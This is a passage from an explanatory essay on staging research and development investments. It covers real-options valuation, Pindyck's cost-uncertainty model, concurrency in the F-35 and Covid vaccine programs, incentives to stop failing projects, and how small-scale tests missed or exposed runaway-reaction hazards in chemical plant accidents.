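| June 1996 | 10.26 | 10.44 | 19.50 |
| December 1996 | 15.05 | 15.45 | 33.88 |

The option tree added less than 5 percent on four of the five dates. Both methods came fairly close to the share price while the drug was at an early stage, but their estimates were less than half the share price by the end. Kellogg and colleagues then assumed faster approval, higher sales and better odds of success for the last two dates, which moved their estimates to 19 percent above the market price and 16 percent below it. They chose these assumptions after seeing the prices, so the better fit shows that optimistic investors could have arrived at such prices, not that the method predicts them.

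*The valuation of a NDA using a 6-fold compound option*, by Cassimon, Engelen and colleagues, treated drug development as six nested options. *Modeling sequential R&D investments*, by Hauschild and Reimsbach (2014), simplified the calculation for such chains to use one tree instead of six. Using the Agouron data, it valued the right to develop a new drug at $60.0 million, compared with a first payment of $2.2 million.

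Hauschild and Reimsbach's value of $60 million for the right to develop the drug is far too high. Their tree starts from a finished drug worth $123.5 million and includes the 75 percent chance of approval after filing, but it leaves out the chances of failure in the five earlier stages. With all six stages included, the average payoff is about $16 million before any costs. They argue that a tree with two branches at each step can combine several sources of uncertainty, but their starting value describes drugs that have already reached the market, so they would still have to account for the ones that don't.

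Pennings and Sereno, in *Evaluating pharmaceutical R&D under technical and economic uncertainty*, model technical and economic risk separately. In their model, a technical failure happens suddenly and ends the project, while the drug's market value drifts up and down. Schwartz (2001), in *Patents and R&D as Real Options*, instead uses computer simulation to value patents and the research they protect.

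Outside the drug industry, Westinghouse tried a combination of option pricing and decision analysis on 13 early research projects at its science and technology center, then applied it to the center's whole portfolio. *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* reports that the resulting choices can differ radically from those based on net present value.

### When cost uncertainty is a reason to wait

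In Geske's formula, the payoff is uncertain and the costs are known. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* reverses this, with a known payoff V and an uncertain cost. Pindyck describes how K, the expected cost to completion, changes over time:

dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz + γK dw.

Here I is the rate of spending, and dz and dw are independent random shocks. The term with β represents technical uncertainty, and it disappears when the firm stops spending because it contains I. The term with γ represents changes in wages, prices and regulations, which continue to affect K while the firm waits.

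If the only uncertainty is technical and the interest rate is zero, the firm should invest as long as K is below (1 + β²/2)V. When β is 1, the standard deviation of the total cost equals its average, and the firm should start a project expected to cost up to one and a half times its payoff. The next table shows the highest acceptable K for a payoff of 10, with 5 percent interest and spending of at most 2 a year.

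| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | No outside changes in cost | Outside changes of 20% a year | Outside changes of 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 47% | 10.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

Even with no uncertainty, the limit is below 10 because the payoff arrives years after the spending starts. Both types of uncertainty make the right to invest more valuable. Technical uncertainty raises the limit, which favors starting, while uncertainty from outside changes lowers it, which favors waiting.

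Pindyck applied this to the American nuclear power stations of 1982, when unpredictable regulation was the main outside influence on cost. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and the average plant was expected to cost $1,435 per kilowatt. Without uncertainty, the highest expected cost at which a plant was worth starting would have been $1,550 per kilowatt, so the average plant was worth building. Technical uncertainty raised this limit to between $1,609 and $1,881. When he also included outside changes in cost, the limit fell to at most about $1,290, and to less than $900 on his higher estimate of those changes. The average plant was then not worth starting. On the higher estimate, a utility should have stopped even plants that were 40 percent complete.

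Pindyck concluded that this appeared to justify some of the cancellations of the time, but it doesn't obviously justify all of them. One plant he lists, Zimmer, was more than 90 percent complete, and a tenth of the average cost is only about $144 per kilowatt. The calculation also assumes that a utility could stop for free and resume later.

The Roberts–Weitzman rule covers only technical uncertainty. Geske's formula covers market uncertainty but assumes fixed payment dates, so it includes the value of being able to stop the project but not of being able to delay it. If a company can postpone stage 2 until prices improve, the project is worth at least as much as the formula gives.

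### Objections and replies

Option pricing assumes that investors can copy the option by trading the underlying asset. In the two-step tree, the investor had to buy a share of a finished project, but there are no shares to buy in a drug that hasn't been developed. Hauschild and Reimsbach reply that a traded asset whose price moves closely with the project's value can stand in for it, which is easier to accept for an oil field than for a new drug. They add that the result is then an upper limit on what the project is worth.

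When no traded asset tracks the project's risk, Pindyck suggests ordinary backward calculation with a chosen discount rate, though he admits that theory then gives little help in choosing the rate. This is less of a problem for technical risk. Whether a molecule works has almost nothing to do with the state of the economy, so investors with many projects can average the risk away, and the valuation can weight each outcome by its actual probability.

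Volatility is also largely a guess. Kellogg and colleagues used 26 percent, based on the value of a best-selling drug at launch. In the two-step tree, the compound option is worth 20 if the project's value moves by 50 percent a year, 6 at 30 percent, and nothing at 20 percent. Hauschild and Reimsbach concede that their results are highly sensitive to this choice and suggest basing it on planning scenarios. A company can also calculate the minimum volatility that would make the project worth starting. If stage 1 costs 5, the project's value must move by more than about 28 percent a year, and managers can debate whether that is plausible.

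Because the inputs are so uncertain, critics suspect that the method can justify almost any project. In *Valuation* (2017), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls option value an "elusive premium." In *Real Options Analysis*, Borison (2003) found that the main approaches to valuing projects as options rest on different and even contradictory assumptions, which their users often leave unstated. The answers can differ widely, as with the two valuations based on the Agouron data, $0.8 million and $60.0 million.

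Defenders of the method can answer that it also rejects projects. Pindyck's average nuclear plant passed the ordinary test because its expected cost was below the limit of $1,550, but it failed once he counted the value of waiting. A sponsor who claims a large option value should also be able to name the results that would make the company stop.

Huchzermeier and Loch (2001) showed in *Project Management Under Risk* that greater uncertainty does not always make flexibility more valuable in R&D, though supporters of option methods often say it does. Uncertainty in R&D can come from a product's performance, its budget, its schedule and what customers require. If some of it remains until after the last decision, it can make the information managers act on less clear.

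In the earlier two-stage project, stage 1 costs 10 and reveals a payoff of 160 or 40, and stage 2 costs 100. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the market changes after stage 2, so that a project expected to pay 160 pays 40, and one expected to pay 40 pays 160. The average payoff is then 130 after good news and 70 after bad news. The value of the staged plan falls from 20 to −10 + ½(130 − 100) = 5. Managers face more uncertainty after stage 1 than in the original example, but their freedom to stop is worth half as much, 15 instead of 30.

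### How many firms use it?

Hauschild and Reimsbach cite a 2006 survey of leading international drug and biotechnology companies, in which about a quarter of R&D managers used option methods to value projects. They also cite several surveys of companies in general, which found that many did not use these methods explicitly. The main obstacles were the complexity of the models and a sense that their results were hard to check. Companies that have reported using option methods include Boeing, BP and Intel.

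The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, recommends option methods as a supplement to risk-adjusted net present value, particularly for early and mid-stage drugs. In its guide *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals*, it considers risk-adjusted net present value easier to defend to licensees and buyers.

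## When does staging pay, and when is it better to run stages at once?

Staging a project lets the funder stop after stage 1, but the project takes longer because stage 2 has to wait for the result of stage 1. Sometimes the funder gains nothing from the delay.

### When the result changes nothing

Take the two-stage project again, with stages that cost 10 and 100. The table raises both payoffs together and leaves the costs alone.

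| Payoffs | Commit to both stages | Pay for stage 1, then decide | Gain from staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 or 40 | −10 | +20 | 30 |
| 190 or 70 | +20 | +35 | 15 |
| 230 or 110 | +60 | +60 | 0 |

The gain shrinks because the funder avoids a smaller loss by stopping. In the last row even the worse payoff covers the cost of stage 2, so the funder has no reason to wait for the result.

The early stage must also be cheap compared with what follows it. Suppose the payoffs are 160 or 40 and the total cost stays at 110, but more of it falls in stage 1.

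| Cost of stage 1 | Cost of stage 2 | Value of the staged plan | Gain from staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | +20 | 30 |
| 40 | 70 | +5 | 15 |
| 60 | 50 | −5 | 5 |
| 80 | 30 | −10 | 0 |

By the last row, the funder has spent so much before the news arrives that finishing is right even after a bad result.

### What a delay costs

With payoffs of 190 or 70, staging is worth 35 and running both stages at once is worth 20, so running them at once is better if the time it saves is worth more than 15 on average. Staging delays the payoff only in the half of cases where the project continues, so the delay would have to reduce the payoff of 190 by more than 30, or about 16 percent.

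The funder could also choose a plan in between, such as spending 20 of the 100 early on parts that take a long time to make. If the news is bad, that 20 is lost, so ordering early costs 10 on average and is worthwhile if the time saved is worth more than that.

If the funder spends 40 early, however, finishing costs only another 60, which is less than even the poor payoff of 70. The funder should then finish whatever stage 1 shows, so the plan is worth 20, the same as committing to everything at the outset. Once the overlap is large enough, continuing is correct even after a poor result, and the test no longer gives the funder a reason to stop.

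### Rival designs at the same time

A funder in a hurry can also try several designs at once and finish only the best. Nelson thought this made the most sense when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. Nelson added that it might sometimes be right to develop several systems completely, test them all and order the best.

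Suppose each prototype costs 10 and is equally likely to reveal a design worth 160 or one worth 40. Building either design costs 100, so the funder doesn't build those worth 40.

| Prototypes allowed | All at once | One after another, stopping at a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 37.5 |

Building two prototypes at once is better than building one, but a third isn't worth its cost. Trying two designs in turn is worth 5 more than trying them together, because the funder buys the second prototype only half of the time. If finishing sooner is worth more than 5, the funder should build both now. A bigger prize justifies building more at once. If a good design paid 400, the best number would be four.

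Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Running several approaches in each round, with further rounds if they fail, earned more than parallel work alone, though extra rounds made little difference.

This assumes that the designs fail for separate reasons. If one flaw in the underlying science would make both fail, a second prototype does not improve the chance of success.

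Parallel work can also serve as insurance for a single part. The F-35 is an American fighter plane that shows the pilot flight and targeting information on the helmet visor, and early helmets had a jittery image and poor night vision. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012), the program began developing a second, less capable helmet while it tried to fix the first, at a cost of more than $80 million. (GAO, the auditor that reviewed the synthetic fuel program, is now called the Government Accountability Office.)

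### Weapons built before the tests were finished

American weapons programs often start production before testing ends, a practice the Defense Department calls *concurrency*. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) asked whether this raised costs. For 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s, he measured overlap as the share of initial field-testing time that planners had scheduled to fall after production was approved.

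| Overlap | Weapons | Average unit cost (plan = 100) | Average delay (% of planned program length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 288 | 49 |
| Medium | 5 | 233 | 71 |
| Low | 5 | 193 | 59 |

Cost growth rose with overlap, but the correlation is only 0.38, so overlap accounts for about 14 percent of the variation. The correlation between overlap and delay is weaker still, at 0.12. In a sample this small, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.38 or stronger nearly one time in five. The order of the groups in the cost column also depends on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which ended up costing more than five times the planned amount. Without it, the high-overlap group averages 208, which is below the medium group.

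The sample also leaves out the worst failures, because Glass could include only weapons that the armed forces had finished and deployed. The Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun went into production well before its tests were complete. The tests then raised doubts about whether it worked at long range, and the government canceled it in 1985 after buying 146. Glass also names programs with heavily overlapping stages that met their main goals without serious delays or cost increases, such as the Pershing I missile in the 1960s.

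In *Design Build Concurrency*, Birchler, Groo and Christle (2009) measured overlap differently, as the share of development money that Congress authorized in the same years as production money. They found no general relationship between overlap and cost growth, and in one comparison the programs with little planned overlap did worse than those with a lot.

Neither study can settle the question, because managers choose how much to overlap the stages. If they overlap them mainly when they already understand the design, the data won't show the harm that overlap would do to a novel weapon.

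The F-35 was novel, and overlapping its development and production looks much worse. Production began in 2006, but the Defense Department did not finish the last phase of the original development program until March 2024. Under a plan that GAO examined in 2009, the department would have bought 62 aircraft by 2010, with 9 percent of the flight tests complete, and 360 by 2013, with 88 percent complete.

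The tests found faults, including cracks in the airframe. In 2012, GAO put the cost of correcting the first 63 aircraft at $373 million, or about $6 million each. Repairs to finished aircraft explain little of the growth in the whole program's estimated cost, from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012. But GAO still blamed most of the program's instability on the overlap, because repeated design changes slowed the production line. This is an auditor's judgment about one program, and there is no version of the same aircraft developed in sequence to compare it with.

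Overlapping the stages also meant that officials learned some things too late to act on them. In 2008, the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, discovered that the cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned, and in 2013 it asked for a different engine design. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), officials decided it was too late because of the effect on cost and schedule. The engine now works harder than intended, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports an official estimate that the extra wear will add $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime costs.

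The formal decision on full-rate production of the F-35 came in March 2024, when more than 990 aircraft were already in service or on their way to it. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), notes that the decision came during a nearly year-long pause in accepting new aircraft, which happened because a set of upgrades wasn't ready. The head of the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that overlap between development and production was the "most critical challenge" for the wider modernization effort.

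Delay was also expensive, as supporters of overlap would point out. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) estimated that the armed services were spending about $8 billion to extend the lives of old aircraft and buy other new ones because the F-35 was late. But the program was late despite the overlap, so the government paid for both the overlap and the delay.

### Vaccines made before the trials ended

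The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case in which running stages at once worked. In 2020, the US government's Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, and companies made doses while the large trials were running. Pfizer paid for its own early production, with a government order to buy doses only if the vaccine was authorized. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna trials began in late July and reported results in November, and both vaccines were in use before the end of the year. Another of the six, from Sanofi and GSK, produced a weak response in older adults, and the companies had to reformulate it.

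The arithmetic resembles that of ordering parts early. Let p be the chance that the vaccine works, m the cost of the early doses and d the value of having them sooner. If the vaccine works, the government would have bought the doses anyway. If it fails, the doses are waste. Early production therefore pays when

**p·d > (1 − p)·m.**

Even if only one vaccine in four worked, early production would be worthwhile as long as the time saved was worth more than three times the cost of the doses. The time was plainly worth that much in a pandemic that was closing schools and businesses and killing thousands of people a day.

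This overlap was safer than the F-35's for two reasons. First, if the vaccine worked, doses made during the trials could be used unchanged, whereas early aircraft needed costly changes. In 2017, for example, the F-35 program's head was considering leaving 108 early aircraft without the upgrade to full combat standard, according to the advocacy group POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* (2017). Second, the trials could still stop the project, because a regulator would have refused a vaccine that failed, however many doses had already been made.

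### What happens when the first experiment gets cheaper

Venture capitalists fund young companies in rounds and drop most of them along the way. In 2006, Amazon began renting out computing power and storage, so new internet companies could find out whether anyone wanted their product before buying servers. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared the sectors that benefited most with other sectors, before and after the change.

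In the sectors that benefited from rented servers, the first funding round shrank by 20 percent on average. Companies that survived for three years or more still raised as much in total as before, which suggests that the spending had moved to a later stage. Renting costs more per unit than owning, but it lets a company that doesn't yet know whether it will survive stop spending if it fails. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money.

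The two-stage model predicts that investors should try more long shots when the first stage becomes cheaper. With payoffs of 160 or 40 and a first stage costing 10, a project is worth trying only if the chance of good news is above one in six. If the first stage costs only 2, the chance needs to be above just one in thirty.

Ewens and colleagues found that the number of first investments each venture firm made per year nearly doubled, without a matching rise in follow-up investments, and that more of the money went to young and inexperienced founders. These companies failed more often, but those that raised a second round gained nearly 20 percent more in value between rounds than similar companies in other sectors. That fits a shift toward long shots, since good news raises an estimate most when few people expected it. If investors had merely lowered their standards, the survivors should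 have looked no better than before.

Cheap tests had costs as well. Investors were less likely to take a seat on the board, so inexperienced founders got less guidance. Investment also shifted toward fields in which an early test is quick and informative, and the share going to complex technologies fell. (Two of the three economists advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, which supplied some of the data.)

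Government grants provide a second test. The US Department of Energy funds small companies in two phases. According to slides the economist Sabrina Howell presented at the National Academies, the first grant is $150,000 for early testing, and winners can apply after a year for $1 million for a later demonstration. Officials rank the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above the cutoff with companies just below it, which should be similar apart from the money. Her 2019 report for the Department of Energy applies this method to applications from 1995 to 2013.

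Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that a first-phase grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, concluded that the money helped because it paid for prototypes, and thought it unlikely that the effect arose because investors took the award as a sign of a good company.

The larger second-phase grant did much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that it had no measurable effect except a small one on patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Almost 40 percent of first-phase winners never applied for it, and she found signs that these were the stronger companies. The result therefore describes companies that still needed government money, and the same grant might have done more for the others. Still, one second-phase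 grant costs the department as much as six first-phase grants, and the evidence favors funding more first-phase grants.

### Who is willing to stop?

In the original example, with payoffs of 160 or 40, the staged plan is worth 20 only if the funder always stops after bad news. If the funder finishes a fraction q of the bad projects, the plan is worth 20 − 30q. Staging therefore adds no value if the funder finishes two out of every three bad projects.

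Small drug companies seem to have this problem. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with smaller ones that had never brought a drug to market. The smaller companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were worse, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III or won approval. If the smaller companies had simply started with weaker drugs, they should have dropped more of them after Phase I.

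The pattern was strongest among small companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one promising drug are reluctant to give it up, while managers at a large company can move on to another.

ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, gives its program directors the power to change or end a project partway through. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined the agency's internal records and found that directors used this power, rewriting milestones, budgets and schedules as results came in and ending some projects early. The records can't show whether the projects that were ended early would have failed.

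The people doing the work usually want to continue, and they often control the information. Suppose a researcher presents bad results as good a fraction h of the time and the funder believes every report. The plan is then worth 20 − 30h, so misreporting reduces its value as much as a funder who won't stop. Honest warnings don't always help either. Birchler and colleagues cite a survey of 300 risk analysts in the defense industry and the Pentagon indicating that managers ignored 18 percent of unfavorable assessments.

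Glass observed that contractors may favor overlapping stages because the government then commits production money sooner, and that managers may favor overlap so that they are still in their jobs when the weapon is delivered.

### Contracts that make stopping easier

Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha showed in 2003 that a loan the investor can exchange for shares can discourage "window dressing", the inflating of early results to avoid being shut down. If the results look excellent, the investor exchanges the loan for shares, and the founder is left with a smaller part of the company. Exaggerating therefore protects the founder from closure but reduces his ownership, and the right terms make it unprofitable. This works only when there is ownership to divide, so it is little use for a grant.

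Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that a contract meant to encourage exploration should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for long-run success. Suppose the researcher in the example values another stage of work at 5, whatever its result. A payment of slightly more than 5 for reporting bad news removes the reason to hide it. The funder pays this half the time, so it costs about 2.5 on average and protects a plan worth 20. The payment may attract people who expect to fail, so the reward for eventual success has to be much larger.

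Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer suggested in 1994 that the investor who knows the project best should pay the same fraction of each new round as she will receive of the final payoff. An investor with a 30 percent share would pay 30 toward stage 2. She would continue after good news, when she would get 48, and stop after bad news, when she would get 12. If she paid 10 for the same share, she would continue in both cases.

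A researcher on a government grant is in much the same position as that last investor, who has a stake in continuing but bears little of the cost. The venture capitalists who backed Howell's first-phase winners had to put up their own money, so they had reason to examine the prototype closely before paying for more work.

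## What can a small-scale test fail to show?

In the two-stage example, stage 1 always reveals the true payoff, but a real first stage is often a small version of the project. *Scale-up*, moving a process from a small test to a larger size, can change how the process behaves. The *accuracy* of a stage is the probability that its result correctly indicates how the full-size project will turn out.

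### How accurate does the first stage have to be?

Suppose stage 1 is right with probability a, whether the project is good or bad. After good news, the payoff is 160 with probability a and 40 otherwise, so finishing is worth 160a + 40(1 − a) − 100 on average, which equals 60(2a − 1). Good news comes half of the time, and stage 1 costs 10, so the staged plan is worth

**30(2a − 1) − 10.**

| Accuracy of stage 1 | Value of the staged plan |
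|---|---|
| 100% | +20 |
| 90% | +14 |
| 80% | +8 |
| 67% | 0 |
| 60% | −4 |

The plan is worth starting only if *a* exceeds two-thirds. If *a* is 60 percent, a funder who treats the test as perfect expects to gain 20 but loses 4 on average.

In this example, passing a bad project costs 60, the same as rejecting a good one. Passing a bad design for a chemical plant can cost far more. If every bad design that passed also caused an accident that did 600 of damage, the test would have to be right more than 94 percent of the time for the plan to be worth starting.

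### Why engineers build pilot plants

A *pilot plant* is a working version of a planned plant, larger than laboratory glassware but much smaller than the real thing. It shows engineers how the main units work together and how much heat and material flow between them, which they need to know before sizing the equipment. In *Scaleup Requirements of the Exxon Catalyzed Coal Gasification Process*, for example, Exxon examined whether an existing government pilot plant could supply the data it needed to design a commercial plant with acceptable risk.

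Even a small pilot plant is expensive, so companies usually build one only when they can't get the information another way. Some companies avoid large jumps in size, while others are comfortable going straight from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant, according to the RAND study *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981).

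### Heat grows faster than the wall that removes it

Many chemical reactions give off heat throughout the liquid, but a cooling jacket removes it only through the vessel's wall. If every dimension of the vessel grows by a factor of s, the volume grows by s³ and the wall area by s², so the wall area per liter falls by a factor of s. Going from 1 liter to 10,000 liters makes s the cube root of 10,000, or about 21.5. For a cube, the wall area per liter falls from 600 square centimeters to about 28.

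A small vessel can lose heat so quickly that a chemist has to warm a mixture that would need constant cooling in a large tank.

The larger vessel also has a narrower margin for error. *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, from the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), explains that the heat a cooling jacket removes rises linearly with the temperature of the mixture, while the heat the reaction produces rises exponentially. If the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, the mixture gets hotter and the reaction speeds up further, a process called *thermal runaway*.

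Suppose a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C of warming, so one extra degree raises heat production by about 7 percent. If the mixture is normally 5°C warmer than the coolant, that extra degree raises heat removal by 20 percent, and the mixture cools back down. If it is normally 20°C warmer, the extra degree raises heat removal by only 5 percent, and the mixture keeps heating up. This continued heating occurs when the normal difference is more than about 14°C.

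Suppose a one-liter vessel holds this reaction steady at 1°C above the coolant. A 10,000-liter vessel of the same shape has 21.5 times less wall area per liter, so to keep the reaction at the same temperature and speed, its coolant must be 21.5°C colder than the reaction. That difference is past the tipping point, so the larger vessel is unstable even though the chemistry is the same.

Engineers also want to know how bad a runaway would be. The *adiabatic temperature rise* is how much the mixture would heat up if none of the reaction's heat escaped. It equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. A mixture that releases 400 kilojoules per kilogram and needs 2 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by 1°C would warm by 200°C. The figure doesn't depend on the size of the vessel, but a small flask loses so much heat that the mixture never warms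 by nearly that much.

Losing cooling is most dangerous when the temperature then rises enough to start a second reaction that doesn't occur at normal temperatures. An engineer who knows only the intended reaction may think that losing cooling would spoil the batch, when it would cause an explosion.

### Why a model can't match everything at once

Stirring creates a similar problem. In a turbulent tank of fixed shape, mixing time varies as 1/N, stirring power per liter as N³D², and blade-tip speed as ND, where N is the stirrer's rotation rate and D is its diameter. The table shows what happens if an engineer keeps one of these constant while scaling up from 1 liter to 10,000 liters.

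| Kept the same | Time to mix | Power per liter | Blade-tip speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to mix | Same | 464 times higher | 21.5 times higher |
| Power per liter | 7.7 times longer | Same | 2.8 times higher |
| Blade-tip speed | 21.5 times longer | 21.5 times lower | Same |

If the laboratory stirrer uses one watt per liter, matching its mixing time in the large tank would take a motor of about 4.6 megawatts. Engineers normally accept slower mixing, which can leave pockets where one ingredient is too concentrated. Matching the flow pattern exactly would require keeping the product of stirrer speed and diameter squared (ND²) constant, so the large stirrer would have to turn 464 times more slowly.

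An engineer has to decide which features matter most for a particular reaction, and the small test is accurate only if that judgment is right. Changing the shape can help, for example by putting cooling coils inside the tank. Adding one ingredient gradually can also help, because the feed rate then limits how fast the reaction releases heat.

### Small samples that imitate a large tank

The middle of a large tank loses heat so slowly that it behaves almost as if it were perfectly insulated. Engineers can reproduce these conditions with a few grams of material in a *calorimeter*, an instrument that measures heat.

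Engineers usually begin with a screening test called differential scanning calorimetry. The instrument heats a few milligrams of the sample at a steady rate and records the temperature at which it starts to give off heat. If the result is worrying, engineers can use accelerating rate calorimetry, which keeps the surroundings as hot as the sample so that almost no heat escapes. The sample then heats itself, as it would in a large tank that had lost its cooling. Engineers use the speed at which temperature and pressure rise to work out how large an emergency vent the full-size vessel needs.

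### Hazards that the small tests missed

T2 Laboratories, a small Florida company, made a fuel additive. According to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of its owners, a chemist, made about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor. The company then went straight to a 2,450-gallon reactor (about 9,300 liters). If the two reactors had the same shape, the larger one would have 1/21 as much wall area per liter. The small reactor had occasionally needed heating but never cooling.

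The chemist's tests never went above 193°C. Above 199°C, the sodium in the mixture starts to react with the solvent, releasing far more heat than the intended reaction. On December 19, 2007, the cooling system apparently failed during the 175th full-size batch. The reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32.

The CSB later reproduced the runaway with about 50 grams of the same mixture. In test cells open to a larger vessel, evaporation cooled the liquid and the cells survived. In sealed cells, the second reaction heated the mixture by as much as 1,300°C per minute and burst them. A small sample was therefore enough to reveal the hazard. T2 missed it because the chemist was looking for the recipe with the best yield, and nobody tested what would happen if the cooling failed.

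There were also warning signs in the full-size reactor, where three of the first ten batches, including the first, heated up unexpectedly. The company changed the recipe each time instead of repeating a batch to find the cause, and it announced a successful start-up after the eleventh. It later made the batches a third larger without any documented analysis of the danger. It eventually made 174 batches without a disaster, which showed only that the cooling usually worked.

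MFG Chemical, in Georgia, tested a new product at the bench and then made three batches in a 30-gallon reactor. For its first full batch, in a 4,000-gallon reactor, it used a different recipe. If the two reactors had the same shape, the larger one would have about one-fifth as much wall area per gallon, and the company did not appreciate how much harder it would be to cool. The reaction ran away and released toxic vapor that sent 154 people to a hospital. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that published sources described the hazards, but that MFG had searched them mainly for patent restrictions.

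The United States exploded Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and it produced 15. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7, producing extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached more than 200 islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died that September.

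Making an earlier test larger would not have been enough to make it accurate. In 1952, the United States exploded a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, so the test provided no information about lithium. A small laboratory sample is enough to measure how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons.

### Hazards that companies already knew about

Morton International made a yellow dye in Paterson, New Jersey. In 1987, a screening test for the company showed that the dye breaks down at high temperatures and releases a lot of heat. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later reported that this starts at 195°C, about 40°C above the normal operating temperature. In 1989, Morton's researchers in England recommended accelerating rate calorimetry and emergency equipment, including a way to add cold water directly to the reactor, but the company neither ran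 the tests nor installed the equipment.

The researchers had also designed the process so that workers added one ingredient in four portions. The Paterson plant changed this to a single addition, which reduced workers' exposure to a toxic chemical but made the heat harder to control. The plant relied on six pilot batches of 80 to 425 gallons, which had stayed within their limits. The team that reviewed the process's safety in 1995 didn't know about the work in England, and it recorded the consequences of a runaway reaction as "Not Applicable."

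In 1996, Morton moved production from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon reactors and made the batches about 9 percent larger, which cut the cooling area per gallon by about 10 percent. The temperature had exceeded its limits in five of the 25 batches before the change, and it did so in three of the next six. Supervisors saw overheating as a dye quality problem. The next batch, in April 1998, exploded and injured nine workers.

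With so few batches, the rise from one in five to three in six could be due to chance. But the operators' notes were a clearer warning. During a batch in 1997, one operator wrote "cooling water of no use."

CSB's *The Explosion at Concept Sciences* (2002) describes how a Pennsylvania company that made hydroxylamine, a chemical used to clean computer chips, moved from laboratory work to a 10-gallon pilot plant and then to a 2,500-gallon tank. The company's safety sheet warned of fire and explosion at concentrations above about 70 percent, yet it designed a process that concentrated the liquid in the tank to more than 85 percent. Its one-page hazard review suggested remote control and protective shielding, but the company installed neither. Its first commercial batch exploded in February 1999, killing five people and injuring 14. In June 2000, a Japanese plant using a similar process exploded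 at the same concentration, killing four.

More accurate tests might have prevented the accidents at T2 and MFG, but Morton and Concept Sciences had already found their hazards at small scale. In the running example, the funder loses as much from a missed warning as from an ignored one, because it finishes a bad project either way.

### How often do first-of-a-kind plants disappoint?

Accident reports can't show how often small tests mislead, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates only plants where something went wrong. It counted 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001. About a third were runaway reactions, but not all of these followed a change of scale. Runaway reactions still happen in plants making ordinary products. AIHA's *CSB* (2026) reports the agency's finding that one caused a 2024 explosion that killed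 two workers at a Kentucky caramel coloring plant.

The RAND study covers a broader sample, although it measured cost and output, not safety. Merrow and colleagues collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used new technology. They adjusted costs for inflation, new regulations, changes in planned size and bad luck such as strikes, so the remaining difference between estimated and actual cost was mostly error in the original estimate.

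Cost estimators usually assumed that an estimate made during research would be within about 40 percent of the final cost, that one made near the end of design would be within about 5 percent, and that errors in either direction were equally likely. The early estimates in the sample were much too low on average, but they became more accurate as each project advanced. More than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

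Most of the variation in cost error depended on how much the technology differed from that of earlier plants, how thoroughly the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Most of the variation in performance depended on how new the technology was and whether the plant handled solids, such as coal or ore, which are harder to process than liquids and gases. Companies could know all of this before they had spent much money.

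The Roberts–Weitzman rule assumes that estimates don't tend to drift as information comes in, but cost estimates in this sample drifted upward, and the drift was partly predictable. A funder should therefore correct an early estimate for the novelty of the technology before applying the rule, much as Weitzman and colleagues did when they added $10 a barrel to the industry's figure for coal fuel.

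Merrow and colleagues also looked for a link between companies' use of pilot plants and how well their full-size plants turned out. They found none, but much of the data was missing. Even with complete data, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies are more likely to build pilot plants for difficult processes, and that difficulty could cancel out any benefit from the pilots.

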